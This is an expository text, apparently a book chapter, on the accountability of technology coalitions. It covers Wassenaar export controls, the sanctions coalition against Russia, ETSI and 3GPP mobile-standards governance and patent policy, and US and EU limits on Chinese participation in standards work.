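To join the Wassenaar Arrangement, a state must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, follow the relevant non-proliferation treaties and regimes, and maintain fully effective export controls. The existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it. China is not a member. Nine countries have joined since the founding: Croatia, Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico, Slovenia and South Africa.

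Casey describes the arrangement as open to virtually any state, which overstates its openness. A country that only buys controlled goods does not qualify, and there is no observer status. One member's objection can block a qualified applicant, which may never learn who objected because deliberations are confidential. Non-members receive outreach in the form of briefings, help with drafting export-control laws, and encouragement to apply the lists voluntarily. According to De Salazar Serantes (2024), in *Multilateral export controls*, this outreach is meant to bring non-members to comply with rules they had no part in making. He is a Spanish diplomat who has attended more than thirty plenary meetings of the regimes, and he supports the policy.

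The Arrangement has two control lists: a Munitions List with 22 main entries and a Dual-Use List with nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Transparency & Responsibility since 1996*, an Experts Group works on the technical text, and the plenary, which usually meets in December, adopts changes by consensus. Governments then write the changes into national law at their own pace. The secretariat publishes the criteria for choosing items, and it publishes each new list with a summary of changes.

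Members debate changes in private, so outsiders normally learn of a control only after it has been adopted. The plenary's public statements also reveal little. De Salazar Serantes reports that heads of delegation spend nearly half their time negotiating a two-page text, which in the end expresses the lowest common denominator.

Every six months, members report to one another their arms deliveries to non-members in eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms. They also report deliveries and refusals of certain dual-use goods. If Sweden refuses to license a sensitive laser for a university in a non-member country, Italy hears of the refusal but may still approve an essentially identical sale. If it does so within three years, it must notify all the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. This duty covers only items on two shorter lists of sensitive and very sensitive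 goods.

Italy might then have to defend its decision to the other governments. This is peer accountability, in Grant and Keohane's terms, and its only sanction is the other members' displeasure. The university receives none of these messages, although they are about it, and must ask Sweden if it wants to know why Sweden refused.

### The control on intrusion software

An episode that began in 2013 shows how a mistake in the list can come to light. Human rights groups were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. Britain and France negotiated the addition of internet traffic monitoring systems and tools connected with "intrusion software" to the Dual-Use List.

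Wassenaar's definition of intrusion software covers programs that evade detection or defeat the protections on a computer or phone, and then extract data or make the device run instructions supplied from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, operate and deliver these programs, and the technology for developing them, but not the programs themselves.

Defenders use the same techniques as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often proves it by writing code that exploits it, then sends the code and an explanation to the manufacturer, which may be abroad. Read literally, the new entry could make that explanation a controlled export. The researcher would then need a licence to warn the manufacturer, and the flaw would stay unfixed while officials considered the application.

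The European Union (EU) added the controls to its own list at the end of 2014. In the United States, export-control rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public, and the Commerce Department normally puts Wassenaar's changes straight into force. This time it published a draft in May 2015 and allowed two months for comments. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada.

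The proposed rule drew more than 200 comments, many from security researchers and technology companies. They objected that it would make it harder to report flaws, test networks and respond to attacks. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Researchers also pointed out that attackers would not apply for licences, so the rule would mainly delay the people trying to repair the damage.

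The department did not put the draft into force. In 2016 the American government went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry itself. The members narrowed part of the wording that December, and in December 2017 they exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. Casey writes that the changes answered concerns that the control could cripple legitimate security research. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

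Outsiders therefore got a hearing from one member government, the United States, which had no legal duty to grant it. Wassenaar's procedure did not require anyone to consult researchers before the 2013 decision or to answer them afterwards. Their comments mattered because the United States could decline to apply the control at home and, as a member, could propose a correction. Any other member could still have blocked the revision, because the consensus rule makes a bad entry as hard to remove as a good one. The National Academies panel had already found this problem in CoCom. Meanwhile, exporters in the EU worked under the original text for about three years.

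The consultation also favoured people who followed American rule-making. Activists whose phones governments had infected were affected at least as much as the researchers, and many of them would have wanted stricter controls. In December 2014 Human Rights Watch and other groups had sent the Arrangement's members an open letter asking them to refuse licences where buyers were likely to use surveillance technology unlawfully. The members had no obligation to reply. Efforts to restrict such exports advanced mostly outside the Arrangement. In 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway started an initiative on export controls and human rights, and 25 countries had endorsed its voluntary code by 2023, according to Casey.

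### Russia's invasion and the coalition of 38

Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member of Wassenaar, in February 2022. The other members could not expel it, because changing the membership required Russia's consent. Russia also belonged to the nuclear and missile regimes and was chairing the missile regime that year.

In December 2022 the Wassenaar plenary failed to agree on significant proposals from US allies. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), treat this as apparent evidence of the harm Russia's membership does. Wolf ran the Commerce Department's export-control policy from 2010 to 2017 and now advises companies on it as a lawyer. Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. The evidence is only apparent because the meetings are confidential and outsiders cannot check who blocked what.

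The Wassenaar Arrangement can evidently still adopt changes that Russia accepts. Russia is still a member, and the arrangement's *Control Lists* in force in 2026 contain changes that members agreed at the 2025 plenary. SWP, a German foreign-policy institute, described the arrangement as frozen in 2023, which was too strong, at least as a forecast.

The controls on Russia had to be agreed outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the United States organised them within weeks. Its new rule required an American licence for any item on the US control list that was going to Russia or Belarus, and officials were to refuse almost all applications. The rule also covered many goods made abroad, because under the foreign direct product rule the United States claims authority over a foreign-made product if the maker used certain American technology or software. A machine made in Osaka could therefore need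 an American licence even if no part of it had ever been in the United States.

The rule exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls under their own laws, and 37 countries did so. A government could write its own restrictions or leave its companies subject to American ones. This gave governments a strong incentive to adopt controls, though many of the 37 wanted to punish the invasion anyway. Casey adds that the American rule can suit an ally that shares the policy but lacks the legal power to impose it, or would rather not take public responsibility for it.

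A country joined this coalition by getting onto a list of exempt countries in an American regulation. The coalition had no charter, secretariat or vote, and the United States judged whether a country's controls were similar enough. SWP notes that so many countries joined, even Switzerland, that both Moscow and Washington were surprised, but that the members were mostly rich countries.

The controls were easier to see than the negotiations behind them because they were published as national and EU law. They also varied across the coalition. A group of economists cited by Casey found that the EU, the United States or both had restricted more than 35 per cent of all product categories. About half of these categories were restricted by both, 31 per cent by the EU alone and 19 per cent by the United States alone. The American government revised its rules in February 2023 partly to close such gaps.

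An organisation subject to these controls has to deal with each jurisdiction separately, as no office hears appeals against the coalition as a whole. On 25 November 2026 the EU tightened its controls on 15 more Russian entities and removed one organisation from its list. The Brussels Times reported in *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) that this organisation had stopped the conduct that put it there and given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia. Changing its behaviour could free it only from the EU's restrictions.

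### Matching lists without a common decision

Western governments also wanted new controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology that would apply well beyond Russia, so the sanctions against Russia offered no legal basis for them. EU members faced a particular difficulty because the European Commission can update the EU's common list, but largely to reflect what the regimes have agreed. A deadlock at Wassenaar could therefore also block updates to the EU list.

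A 2021 EU regulation provided a partial way round it. One member state can adopt a national control, and once the Commission has published it, other member states can require licences for the same items. Spain listed quantum computing and other emerging technologies in May 2023, and the Commission published the Spanish list that October. France and the Netherlands introduced quantum controls in 2024, as did Britain and Canada. In September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum and chip technology and exempted countries with equivalent rules, as it had done over Russia.

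The lists were very similar. Several governments set the same threshold for quantum computers, 34 qubits (the units in which such machines hold information) combined with a low enough error rate. When reporters asked for the scientific reasoning behind the number, officials would not disclose it. The governments were unlikely to have all chosen 34 by coincidence, so they had presumably agreed on it together. But no common body had adopted the threshold, published it or offered to explain it.

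In September 2025 the Commission added many such items to the EU's common list, which gave exporters across the EU one list to follow. The additions included quantum computers and their cooling equipment, machines for etching and patterning chips, advanced computing chips, and 3D printers.

Companies outside the coordinating countries have more trouble learning about controls adopted this way than about Wassenaar's. Wassenaar announces each December that its members have changed the list. With matching national lists, a buyer has to compare several countries' regulations to discover a shared control, much as scholars once reconstructed CoCom's list. A parliament can still question its own minister about the national rule, but the minister can answer that any change would break the alignment with the allies, whose officials the parliament cannot question.

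### Proposals for a new regime

In the trade journal WorldECR in May 2022, Wolf and Weinstein proposed replacing this improvisation with a permanent fifth regime, alongside the other four, for a core group of what they called techno-democracies. It would take up ordinary non-proliferation controls that Russia blocked. It would also address issues outside the existing regimes' mandates, including China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, the use of civilian technology by the Chinese and Russian armed forces, supply-chain security, and surveillance that violates human rights.

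They advised the allies to start small, by first writing down the controls on Russia that they had already agreed. The allies would then adopt a charter and, as a trial, align their rules on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would need legal powers that most allies lacked, to control unlisted goods and to single out particular countries. In return, members would trade more freely with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory.

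By June 2023 they had heard three main objections: that officials had no time for the work, that nobody had a clear idea of the new regime's scope or founding members, and that China would retaliate. They replied that legislatures could pay for more staff, that the allies could draw up a common vision, and that countries acting together could blunt retaliation, as they had when China pressured Lithuania. They conceded that the fear of retaliation was legitimate for countries that depended on Chinese trade. Their strongest argument was that controls the United States imposes alone eventually fail and antagonise its allies in the meantime.

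Other specialists doubt that a formal regime is necessary. According to Casey, some think a few countries can act together on technologies that only they produce, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did over chip-making equipment in 2023. Casey also notes that Europe trades far more with China than it ever did with the Soviet Union, so agreeing on a named target would be harder than it was in CoCom. SWP saw an opening for Europe in a wider group, where the EU could join South Korea and Japan in pressing for decision-making rules that prevented the United States from determining alone what the group controlled.

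De Salazar Serantes favours a more modest mechanism, a standing forum in which like-minded suppliers would update their lists and share information. They would stay in the four regimes, where they still need to negotiate with Russia and, in the nuclear group, with China.

### A cartel of suppliers?

None of these designs gives a say to the countries that buy the technology, many of which already resent the existing regimes. De Salazar Serantes reports the criticism that the regimes hinder trade and work like a cartel to protect their members' industries. He considers this unfair and contradicted by the facts. He also accuses some member governments of hypocrisy for sitting in the regimes while encouraging the critics elsewhere.

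The discontent is broad enough to win a vote in the UN General Assembly, which in 2022 passed a resolution proposed by China on peaceful uses of technology by 88 votes to 54, with 31 abstentions. The resolution objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and called for universal, non-discriminatory agreements on proliferation. North Korea, Iran and Syria had obvious reasons of their own to vote for it, but South Africa, a member of Wassenaar, also voted in favour.

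Export-control regimes partly resemble cartels. In a commercial cartel, competing sellers agree to restrict supply, usually so that they can charge more. Export-control regimes also bring competing sellers together to restrict supply, and their members worry about one another's sales for commercial as well as military reasons. But the sellers lose revenue when they refuse a customer, and Wassenaar's rules leave each of them free to sell. The comparison would be harder to reject for a new regime whose members had promised to coordinate refusals, exempted one another, and treated a rival's economic rise as a reason for control.

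Wolf and Weinstein anticipated some of this. In their first article, they ruled out protectionism but admitted that the line between a security control and a trade policy would be hard to draw. In the second, they dropped supply-chain security and Chinese economic dominance from their main list of problems and proposed ten standards for national export-control agencies. The eighth forbids controls with purely protectionist aims. Under the ninth, agencies should consult experts from industry, government and academia, who might have caught the flaw in the intrusion-software entry before its adoption. But no standard gives a foreign buyer notice, a hearing or reasons, and the members themselves, rather than an outside judge, would decide whether a control was protectionist.

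De Salazar Serantes would try to win outsiders over with benefits. Interested states would endorse a statement of principles in exchange for technology, investment or a place in supply chains. He rejects universal membership as unworkable because he thinks it would bring every geopolitical quarrel into a technical forum. Wassenaar's trouble with a single hostile member supports him on that point. But under his scheme, a state that signed the principles would still have no part in writing the control list.

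## Mobile phone standards from GSM to 3GPP

A coalition that writes a mobile phone standard wants outsiders to use its work, whereas an export-control coalition keeps goods from them. Every country that adopts the standard adds customers for the phones and places where they work. GSM, the digital system that replaced Europe's analogue mobile networks in the 1990s, began as a project of western European telephone administrations. 3GPP, the partnership that later took over its development, also has partner bodies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Commercial interest opened the work to almost any company, but it also gave the companies already involved a reason to fill the standard with their own patents, which latecomers had to pay to use.

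### From telephone administrations to company members

In the early 1980s, a car phone bought in one western European country often did not work in the next because the two countries' analogue systems were incompatible. In 1982 the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT) set up a group to design a common digital system. CEPT's members were national administrations, most of which ran their country's telephone service as a monopoly. Manufacturers could advise them, but neither manufacturers nor users were members.

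In September 1987, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising to buy GSM equipment and open services by 1991. Manufacturers could count on a market before the specification was complete. The memorandum also gave the operators more bargaining power, because a supplier that ignored the standard would have found few buyers for a digital network in western Europe.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), founded in 1988 on the European Commission's recommendation, soon took over the technical work. Manufacturers, operators, ministries, universities and user groups could all join it directly. CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, admit only national standards bodies. Volpato and Eliantonio (2024), in *The participation of civil society in ETSI*, consider ETSI's membership rules more democratic for this reason. Companies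 from outside Europe can join as associates, with somewhat limited voting rights. In 2021 ETSI had 948 members from 64 countries, including 165 associates.

### Patents in the GSM standard

A company that cannot get a licence for a patent can usually design its product another way, but a standard may remove that option. If the GSM specification requires phones to compress speech by a particular method, a patent on that method is called standard-essential, because nobody can make a compliant phone without the patent holder's permission.

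In 1988, CEPT's patent panel warned that the market might favour large multinationals over smaller firms unless all manufacturers and operators made the same promises to license their patents, according to Pocknell and Djavaherian's *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*.

The early GSM market bore out the warning. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*, compiled a database of essential GSM patents from patent statistics and manufacturers' declarations to ETSI. Bekkers and Martinelli (2011), in *Knowledge positions in high-tech markets*, summarise that work as showing that one company could fully dictate who entered the market. That company, Motorola, preferred exchanging patents to selling licences, and made exchange deals with a few large manufacturers, including Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel.

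Suppose two manufacturers each hold ten essential patents. They can let each other use them, and little money need change hands. A third manufacturer with no patents has nothing to trade, so it must pay both of them and every other owner, if they will license at all. Bekkers and Martinelli put typical royalties at about 8 per cent for a GSM phone and 12 per cent for one that also used third-generation (3G) technology. If the owners charged these rates on the selling price, the newcomer would pay $8 to $12 on a $100 phone, a cost that its established rivals largely avoided. (The estimates date from around 2010, so they are only a rough guide to the early market.)

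The third manufacturer could join ETSI and read the specification like anyone else, but the manufacturers whose patents were in the standard could still decide whether it sold any phones. Bekkers and West (2006), in *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*, conclude that the GSM patents brought revenue to a small subset of the participants and created a high barrier for later entrants.

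### The patent policy of 1993 and the revolt against it

ETSI's first attempt at a remedy was a strict policy, adopted in 1993, that required members to promise in advance to license any patent that turned out to be essential. A member that wanted to withhold a patent had to identify it within 180 days after a standard's work programme was published, even if the member took no part in the work. According to *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024), the programme might be a half-page description of general requirements. Companies would therefore have had to guess which of their patents a future standard might need. The policy also limited total royalties, sent disputes to binding arbitration, and set different terms for importers and for manufacturers in Europe.

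Schindler summarises the recollections of Ruud Peters, a former patent chief at Philips who sat on ETSI's patent committee from 1989 to 1994. Peters says the policy came mainly from network operators who wanted cheaper equipment. Philips, Motorola, AT&T and Apple objected to it. One concern was that a competitor could propose a company's most valuable invention for a standard and so force the company to license it.

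In 1992 the European Commission said that it preferred "tried and proven principles". An American association of computer and business equipment makers later filed a formal complaint with the Commission, and the US government became involved. The Commission then asked ETSI whether a compulsory promise to license might itself break competition law. ETSI never put the licensing policy into effect.

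On 23 November 1994, ETSI's General Assembly approved a simpler policy, which has changed little since. Members declare the patents they think may be essential and state whether they will license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI must find another technical solution or abandon the work. Bekkers and Martinelli report that almost every owner eventually agrees. The new policy dropped the royalty limit and binding arbitration, and did not define "fair" or "reasonable".

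The revolt made ETSI answer to companies and a government outside Europe, whereas CoCom never answered to foreign buyers. But the outsiders who prevailed were powerful and had patents to protect. Small manufacturers that would have gained from a royalty limit had no comparably powerful allies except the operators, who lost.

The meaning of the 1994 compromise is still disputed. Pocknell and Djavaherian argue that patent owners promised to license anyone who implements the standard, and that the policy's main purpose was to comply with competition law. Peters replies that members had only makers of finished devices in mind, not component makers, and that the policy's aim was to prevent a missing licence from blocking a standard.

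Both accounts come from interested parties. Pocknell owns a consultancy whose founders helped develop the policy, and Djavaherian is a patent-licensing lawyer. Schindler's article appeared on the website of Sisvel, a patent-licensing company. Other researchers have trouble checking either version because ETSI keeps many of its historical records confidential to members. Several of the early documents that Pocknell and Djavaherian use became public only as exhibits in a lawsuit between TCL, a phone maker, and Ericsson, a supplier of network equipment.

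Courts have had to define the terms that ETSI left undefined. By one estimate, which both accounts cite, about three quarters of all lawsuits over standard-essential patents concern patents declared to ETSI. Court rulings provide legal accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, but only companies that can pay for patent litigation are likely to benefit.

The number of patents claimed as essential also grew, from 140 for GSM to 1,227 for its 3G successor, UMTS, according to Bekkers and West. In January 1999 a group of 40 wireless companies was still looking for a way to control the total cost of licences. Its members had considered a joint licensing scheme with a limit on royalties, according to the UMTS IPR Working Group's *Third Generation Mobile Communications* (1999). The chairman asked senior executives what limit would be reasonable. Most would not be specific, and the answers he got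 ranged from 5 to 15 per cent. The industry never adopted a binding limit.

These counts overstate how many patents a phone maker needs, because companies sometimes declare patents that turn out not to be essential. Bekkers and Martinelli cite a 2010 study that found that a company's involvement in drafting a standard predicted its claims of essentiality better than the technical merit of its patents did. If that is right, companies that take part in drafting gain financially at the expense of those that don't.

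### A partnership of regional bodies

In the 1990s other regions had their own digital systems. ETSI joined with one American, one South Korean and two Japanese standards bodies to write a common 3G specification. They signed the partnership agreement in Copenhagen on 4 December 1998, according to 3GPP's *20 Years*. A Chinese body was among the partners by October 1999, and India's joined later. According to 3GPP, the agreement admits any open standards organisation "irrespective of geographical location" if it has official status in its country or region and accepts the project's scope.

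The seven current partners, as listed by ATIS, the American one, are:

| Country or region | Partner bodies |
|---|---|
| Europe | ETSI |
| United States | ATIS |
| China | CCSA |
| Japan | ARIB and TTC |
| South Korea | TTA |
| India | TSDSI |

Africa, Latin America and the Middle East have no 3GPP partner body of their own. 5G-ACIA's *About 3GPP* explains that a company joins 3GPP through one of the seven partner bodies. A Kenyan or Brazilian company therefore has to join through another region's body, for example as an associate member of ETSI.

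3GPP writes specifications that its partners have agreed to adopt as their own standards. In Europe, a 3GPP specification is therefore an ETSI standard, according to UKTIN's *Background and Scope*. Under its early rules, the partnership "is not a legal entity" (3GPP, 1999), which makes it difficult to sue.

### Consensus, votes and chairs

Engineers from member companies develop the standards in specialised groups. A company submits a written proposal, competitors respond with objections, test results or their own proposals, and the chair looks for a text the group can accept. The chair also decides whether the group has reached consensus, which means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, even if agreement is not unanimous.

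If consensus fails, the chair can call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. A minority of 30 per cent can therefore block one, but a single company normally cannot. In CoCom or Wassenaar, by contrast, any one government could block a decision.

Each member has one vote, but a large corporation may enrol several subsidiaries as separate members. Since February 2024 the voting software has enforced a limit of 16 votes per corporate group in any ballot, with no more than 8 through any one partner body, according to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*. A multinational can still cast 16 times as many votes as a small company. Members also had to send delegates to meetings in person to earn voting rights, because 3GPP regarded attendance as proof of commitment, until the Covid-19 pandemic forced it to revisit the rule.

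Because chairs have so much discretion, the rules for choosing them matter. Under the rules in force in 2021, as Baron and Kanevskaia describe them in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, each working group elects its chair every two years by secret ballot. If there is more than one candidate, the winner needs 71 per cent. If nobody reaches that, the leading candidates go to a second ballot. A chair's vice-chairs and successor should come from other regions and companies, unless nobody else is available.

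Chairs must act impartially, but they are volunteers whose employers usually have a stake in the result, and candidates need a letter of support from a member. A participant who thinks a chair is biased can have an objection recorded and then take it to the Project Co-ordination Group, 3GPP's governing committee. Thirty per cent of a working group can request a vote on dismissing the chair. If 71 per cent of the votes are in favour, the result counts as a recommendation to dismiss.

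In 2011 TruePosition, an American company that made technology for locating phones, sued Ericsson, Qualcomm and Alcatel-Lucent, along with ETSI and 3GPP, in Pennsylvania. It alleged that the three companies had used their positions as chairs to keep its method out of the fourth-generation (4G) standard. The defendants settled before any court decided whether this was true.

Baron and Kanevskaia also examined who attends and who leads in 3GPP, using data up to about 2020. Westerners made up a clear majority of participants. The Chinese share had grown, but it was considerably smaller among chairs than among attendees. Huawei sent the most people to meetings, and Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm all held many chairs. Working for a European company seemed to improve a candidate's chances, despite the rules on regional balance. In March 2025, members elected Younsun Kim of the South Korean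 company Samsung to succeed Wanshi Chen of Qualcomm as leader of the radio technology group.

In one study, experience in standards work was the best predictor of becoming a chair. Companies that can afford to send many engineers year after year therefore gain leadership positions as well as votes. This helps explain the rise of Huawei, which some American officials saw as a threat and tried to counter by restricting cooperation with the company.

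Outsiders can follow most of this. 3GPP has published its specifications, companies' proposals and meeting reports on its website from the beginning, including the report of its first meeting in December 1998. A reader with enough patience and technical knowledge can find out which company proposed a requirement and who opposed it. In CoCom, even exporters struggled to learn why the committee had refused their requests.

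### The ITU's endorsement

3GPP's specifications also pass through a universal body, the ITU. For each generation of mobile technology, the ITU publishes minimum requirements and invites proposals. Independent groups evaluate the proposals, and the ITU then issues a formal recommendation listing the technologies that qualify. It completed this process for the fifth generation (5G) in February 2021.

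By then operators in several countries had been selling 5G services for almost two years, so a refusal would have come too late to stop them. States have more influence at the start, when they agree on the requirements. India, for example, persuaded the ITU to include a test for rural coverage, where a single mast has to serve a large area. India's standards body then submitted a variant of the 3GPP technology designed to pass this test. The ITU recognised the variant as a separate 5G technology, and 3GPP later adopted its main features to avoid a split.

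India could press 3GPP from outside, through the ITU, and from within, through its partner body in 3GPP. It also had several hundred million mobile customers, so it could threaten to split the market. A smaller country with the same rural problem could have voted in the ITU, but it could hardly have made that threat.

### The choice of codes for 5G

A 2016 dispute over error-correcting codes shows how these rules work when a lot of money depends on a decision. Noise corrupts radio signals, so a transmitter adds extra bits to each message that let the receiver find and repair mistakes. An error-correcting code is the rule for calculating those bits. A better code gets more data through the same radio channel. The choice of code also affects whose patents end up in every phone and whose engineers have a head start in designing the chips.

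Three types of error-correcting code were the main candidates for 5G. Some companies wanted to improve the turbo codes used in 3G and 4G. Qualcomm, Samsung and others backed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which the American engineer Robert Gallager had devised around 1960. Huawei led the support for polar codes, which the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published in 2009. Huawei had done much of their later development.

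The companies submitted simulation results, but these depended on assumptions about the decoder and message length, so they did not settle the matter. At a meeting in Lisbon in October 2016, the working group chose LDPC codes for large blocks of user data and postponed the decision on small ones. When it met again in Reno, Nevada, in November, Huawei and its supporters wanted polar codes for the small blocks. Their opponents argued that a phone should not need two decoders for the same kind of data. The group agreed to use LDPC codes for all user data and polar codes for most control information, the short messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit.

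The group made these decisions by consensus, without a formal ballot. But companies had signed the competing proposals, so everyone in the room could count the supporters on each side. The division was reasonable on engineering grounds, since polar codes perform well on short messages. It also allowed both camps to claim patents on 5G, which probably made it easier to accept.

The public record had an unexpected effect eighteen months later, in May 2018, when people on Chinese social media accused Lenovo, a Chinese computer and phone maker, of betraying Huawei by supporting LDPC codes in the first round. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, published a letter defending the company's patriotism, and Huawei confirmed that Lenovo had supported polar codes in the later round. Lenovo had to explain its conduct to people with no place in 3GPP, who could demand an explanation only because they knew how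 it had acted. But they judged the company by its loyalty to a national champion, and engineers who expect that kind of scrutiny may find it harder to support a foreign competitor's better idea.

### Who can afford to take part

The work takes a great deal of expert time. *Licensing Standards Essential Patents* (2024) reports that about 200 companies spent more than 886,000 hours on the 2G standards over 15 years. For 4G, more than 320 companies had spent over a million hours in about nine years. On these figures, the annual effort nearly doubled, from about 59,000 hours to about 111,000. The figures don't show how much companies differ. A company such as Huawei sends far more people than a small firm that follows one topic.

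Consumer groups, trade unions and environmental organisations have even less capacity, although mobile standards affect the people they represent. For example, 3GPP specifies how networks protect subscribers' identities and enable the police to intercept calls.

The best evidence on the position of consumers, environmental interests, workers and small businesses comes from ETSI. Volpato and Eliantonio studied four organisations that EU law recognises as representing these groups, and assessed ETSI's "throughput legitimacy", which depends on the quality of the decision-making process rather than on who elected the decision-makers or how good the results are. Formally, the four organisations do well, because they are full members of ETSI and can see its documents, attend its meetings and vote on technical drafts.

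But in many ETSI votes, a member's weight depends on its financial contribution, which for companies depends on turnover. In 2022 each of the four organisations had a weight of 1, while some corporations held more than 100 through their various entities. Votes are rare, but everyone knows how one would end, and this affects how consensus is reached. A representative of the small-business organisation said of objecting, "You will only force the group to go to a vote". A chair who expects the objector to lose has little reason to treat the objection as sustained opposition.

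Eight of the study's ten interviews were with the four organisations, which want more influence. The voting weights, however, come from ETSI's own rules, and ETSI has accepted part of the criticism. A reform planned for 2024 raised the minimum weight from 1 to 3 and cut the maximum for a single entity from 45 to 29, which still leaves a ratio of almost ten to one. The four organisations have also been able to comment directly on draft European standards since 2023, alongside changes that followed an EU reform of voting in standards bodies. Like any other member, they can appeal against a technical group's decision to ETSI's board or its General Assembly, even if they took no part in the work.

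ETSI had earlier created the post of a volunteer advocate for social and small-business interests. The consumer organisation's representative described the programme as a "lightning rod" that deflected criticism of ETSI.

These findings apply only partly to 3GPP, which does not weight votes by turnover. A consumer organisation could join it through ETSI and have the same single vote as a small manufacturer. It would then have to find engineers who could follow several working groups and pay for them to attend meetings on three continents. 3GPP comes close to meeting the WTO principles on openness and transparency, but it does much less to help those who cannot afford to participate.

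Stephen Temple, a former British official who helped to draft the operators' memorandum of 1987, argues instead that in a competitive market, the market determines whether a standard is legitimate. This argument has some force for GSM, which spread far beyond Europe because operators elsewhere chose it over rival systems. Volpato and Eliantonio disagree, holding that a more inclusive process produces standards that respond better to society's needs. Temple's argument also weakens as a standard succeeds. An operator in the 1990s could choose between GSM and its competitors, but someone who dislikes a privacy feature of 5G today cannot buy a phone that follows another worldwide 5G standard.

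## Excluding Chinese suppliers from standards work

Huawei's engineers helped write the 5G standard alongside their American and European competitors. Since 2019 the United States and the EU have both tried to restrict this kind of Chinese involvement. The US government limited what American companies could tell Huawei. The EU reserved certain votes on European standards for its national standards bodies, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed barring suppliers from designated countries from some standards work.

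### Huawei on the Entity List

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Under American law, explaining a technology to a foreign company's engineer can count as an export. Published information is exempt, so an American company could still submit a proposal that 3GPP would post on its website.

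But much of the work on a standard happens in conversation. If an American engineer told a Huawei engineer during a break why a chip design overheats, and the explanation never appeared in a public document, the American's employer could not be sure whether this was an unlicensed export, which can bring heavy fines and even prison. Engineers at some American companies stopped dealing with Huawei in standards groups. The IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, briefly barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals, until the department clarified the rules.

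The listing did not keep Huawei out of any 3GPP meeting. Its engineers could still make proposals, while the Americans who might have argued with them were careful about what they said. Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* describes two American institutions' responses. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work, said that a standard's global relevance depends on how it was developed, not on who developed it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the same Commerce Department that had listed Huawei, said that American, European and Chinese companies should be able to collaborate.

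The department loosened the rule in stages. Its first temporary licence covered 5G standards work, but in August 2019 the department dropped that part and issued guidance that left the status of unpublished discussions unclear. In June 2020 it let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence when developing a standard in a recognised body. It extended this permission in September 2022 to every organisation on the Entity List and to some software, and in July 2024 it revised its definition of the standards work that qualifies.

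American companies and members of Congress had pressed for these changes because they feared losing influence over 5G. Huawei also benefited, as Chinese buyers had in 1957, although nobody was required to listen to the company.

It is hard to tell how far American participation fell, because most of the evidence is testimony from companies and trade associations that wanted the rule relaxed. *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues, reports that American companies still made up 21 per cent of 3GPP's members in 2022 and Chinese companies 15 per cent. Neither side had left, but membership figures cannot show whether engineers had stopped talking to one another, which was the complaint. The pandemic also moved meetings online in 2020 and reduced informal conversation for everyone.

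### European votes on European standards

The EU was worried about who decides on the standards that support its laws. The Commission can ask a European standards organisation to write a standard to accompany a law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that products following it comply with the law. A manufacturer may prove compliance in another way, but this is usually more expensive. The people who approve the standard therefore strongly influence what the law requires in practice.

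The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) reserves some of these decisions for representatives of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Since July 2023, only they may accept or refuse a Commission request for a standard, approve the new projects needed to fulfil it, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The Commission may send requests only to organisations that follow this rule, so one that refused would lose its role in writing standards for EU law.

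The regulation's preamble welcomes cooperation with international participants but holds that national bodies are best placed to protect the EU's interests, policy objectives and values. When the Commission announced the plan, it said more bluntly that standards supporting EU policy "must be decided by European players". The plan was aimed mainly at ETSI, where companies vote directly, because national bodies already held the votes in CEN and CENELEC.

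Even in ETSI the change was narrower than the Commission's language suggests. Bauer and colleagues explain that under the old rules all full members, including the European subsidiaries of foreign companies, took part in a weighted vote on whether to accept a request. But when members voted on a finished harmonised standard, ETSI also counted the votes of the European national bodies separately, and that count determined whether the standard took effect in Europe. The main change was therefore that national bodies gained control over which projects began.

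ETSI's General Assembly created a group to take the reserved decisions. The *Terms of Reference of the National Standardisation Bodies Group* limit membership to national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). National bodies from elsewhere, such as Britain's, may join the discussion but cannot vote. Companies still draft the standards, so a Huawei engineer can write a clause and defend it in a technical committee, but Huawei has no vote on whether the finished text becomes a European standard.

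Bauer and colleagues, writing for a Brussels think tank on trade policy, argue that the reform weakens a system whose strength is that markets drive it. They expect about 30 national debates to replace one European debate. A multinational can lobby a dozen national bodies, but a small company may manage only one, so the reform could help the large firms the Commission wanted to restrain. They also predict delays, because national bodies already had 24 weeks to comment and vote on a draft, and the smaller ones lack specialists. If foreign companies lost interest, they might write their own standards elsewhere.

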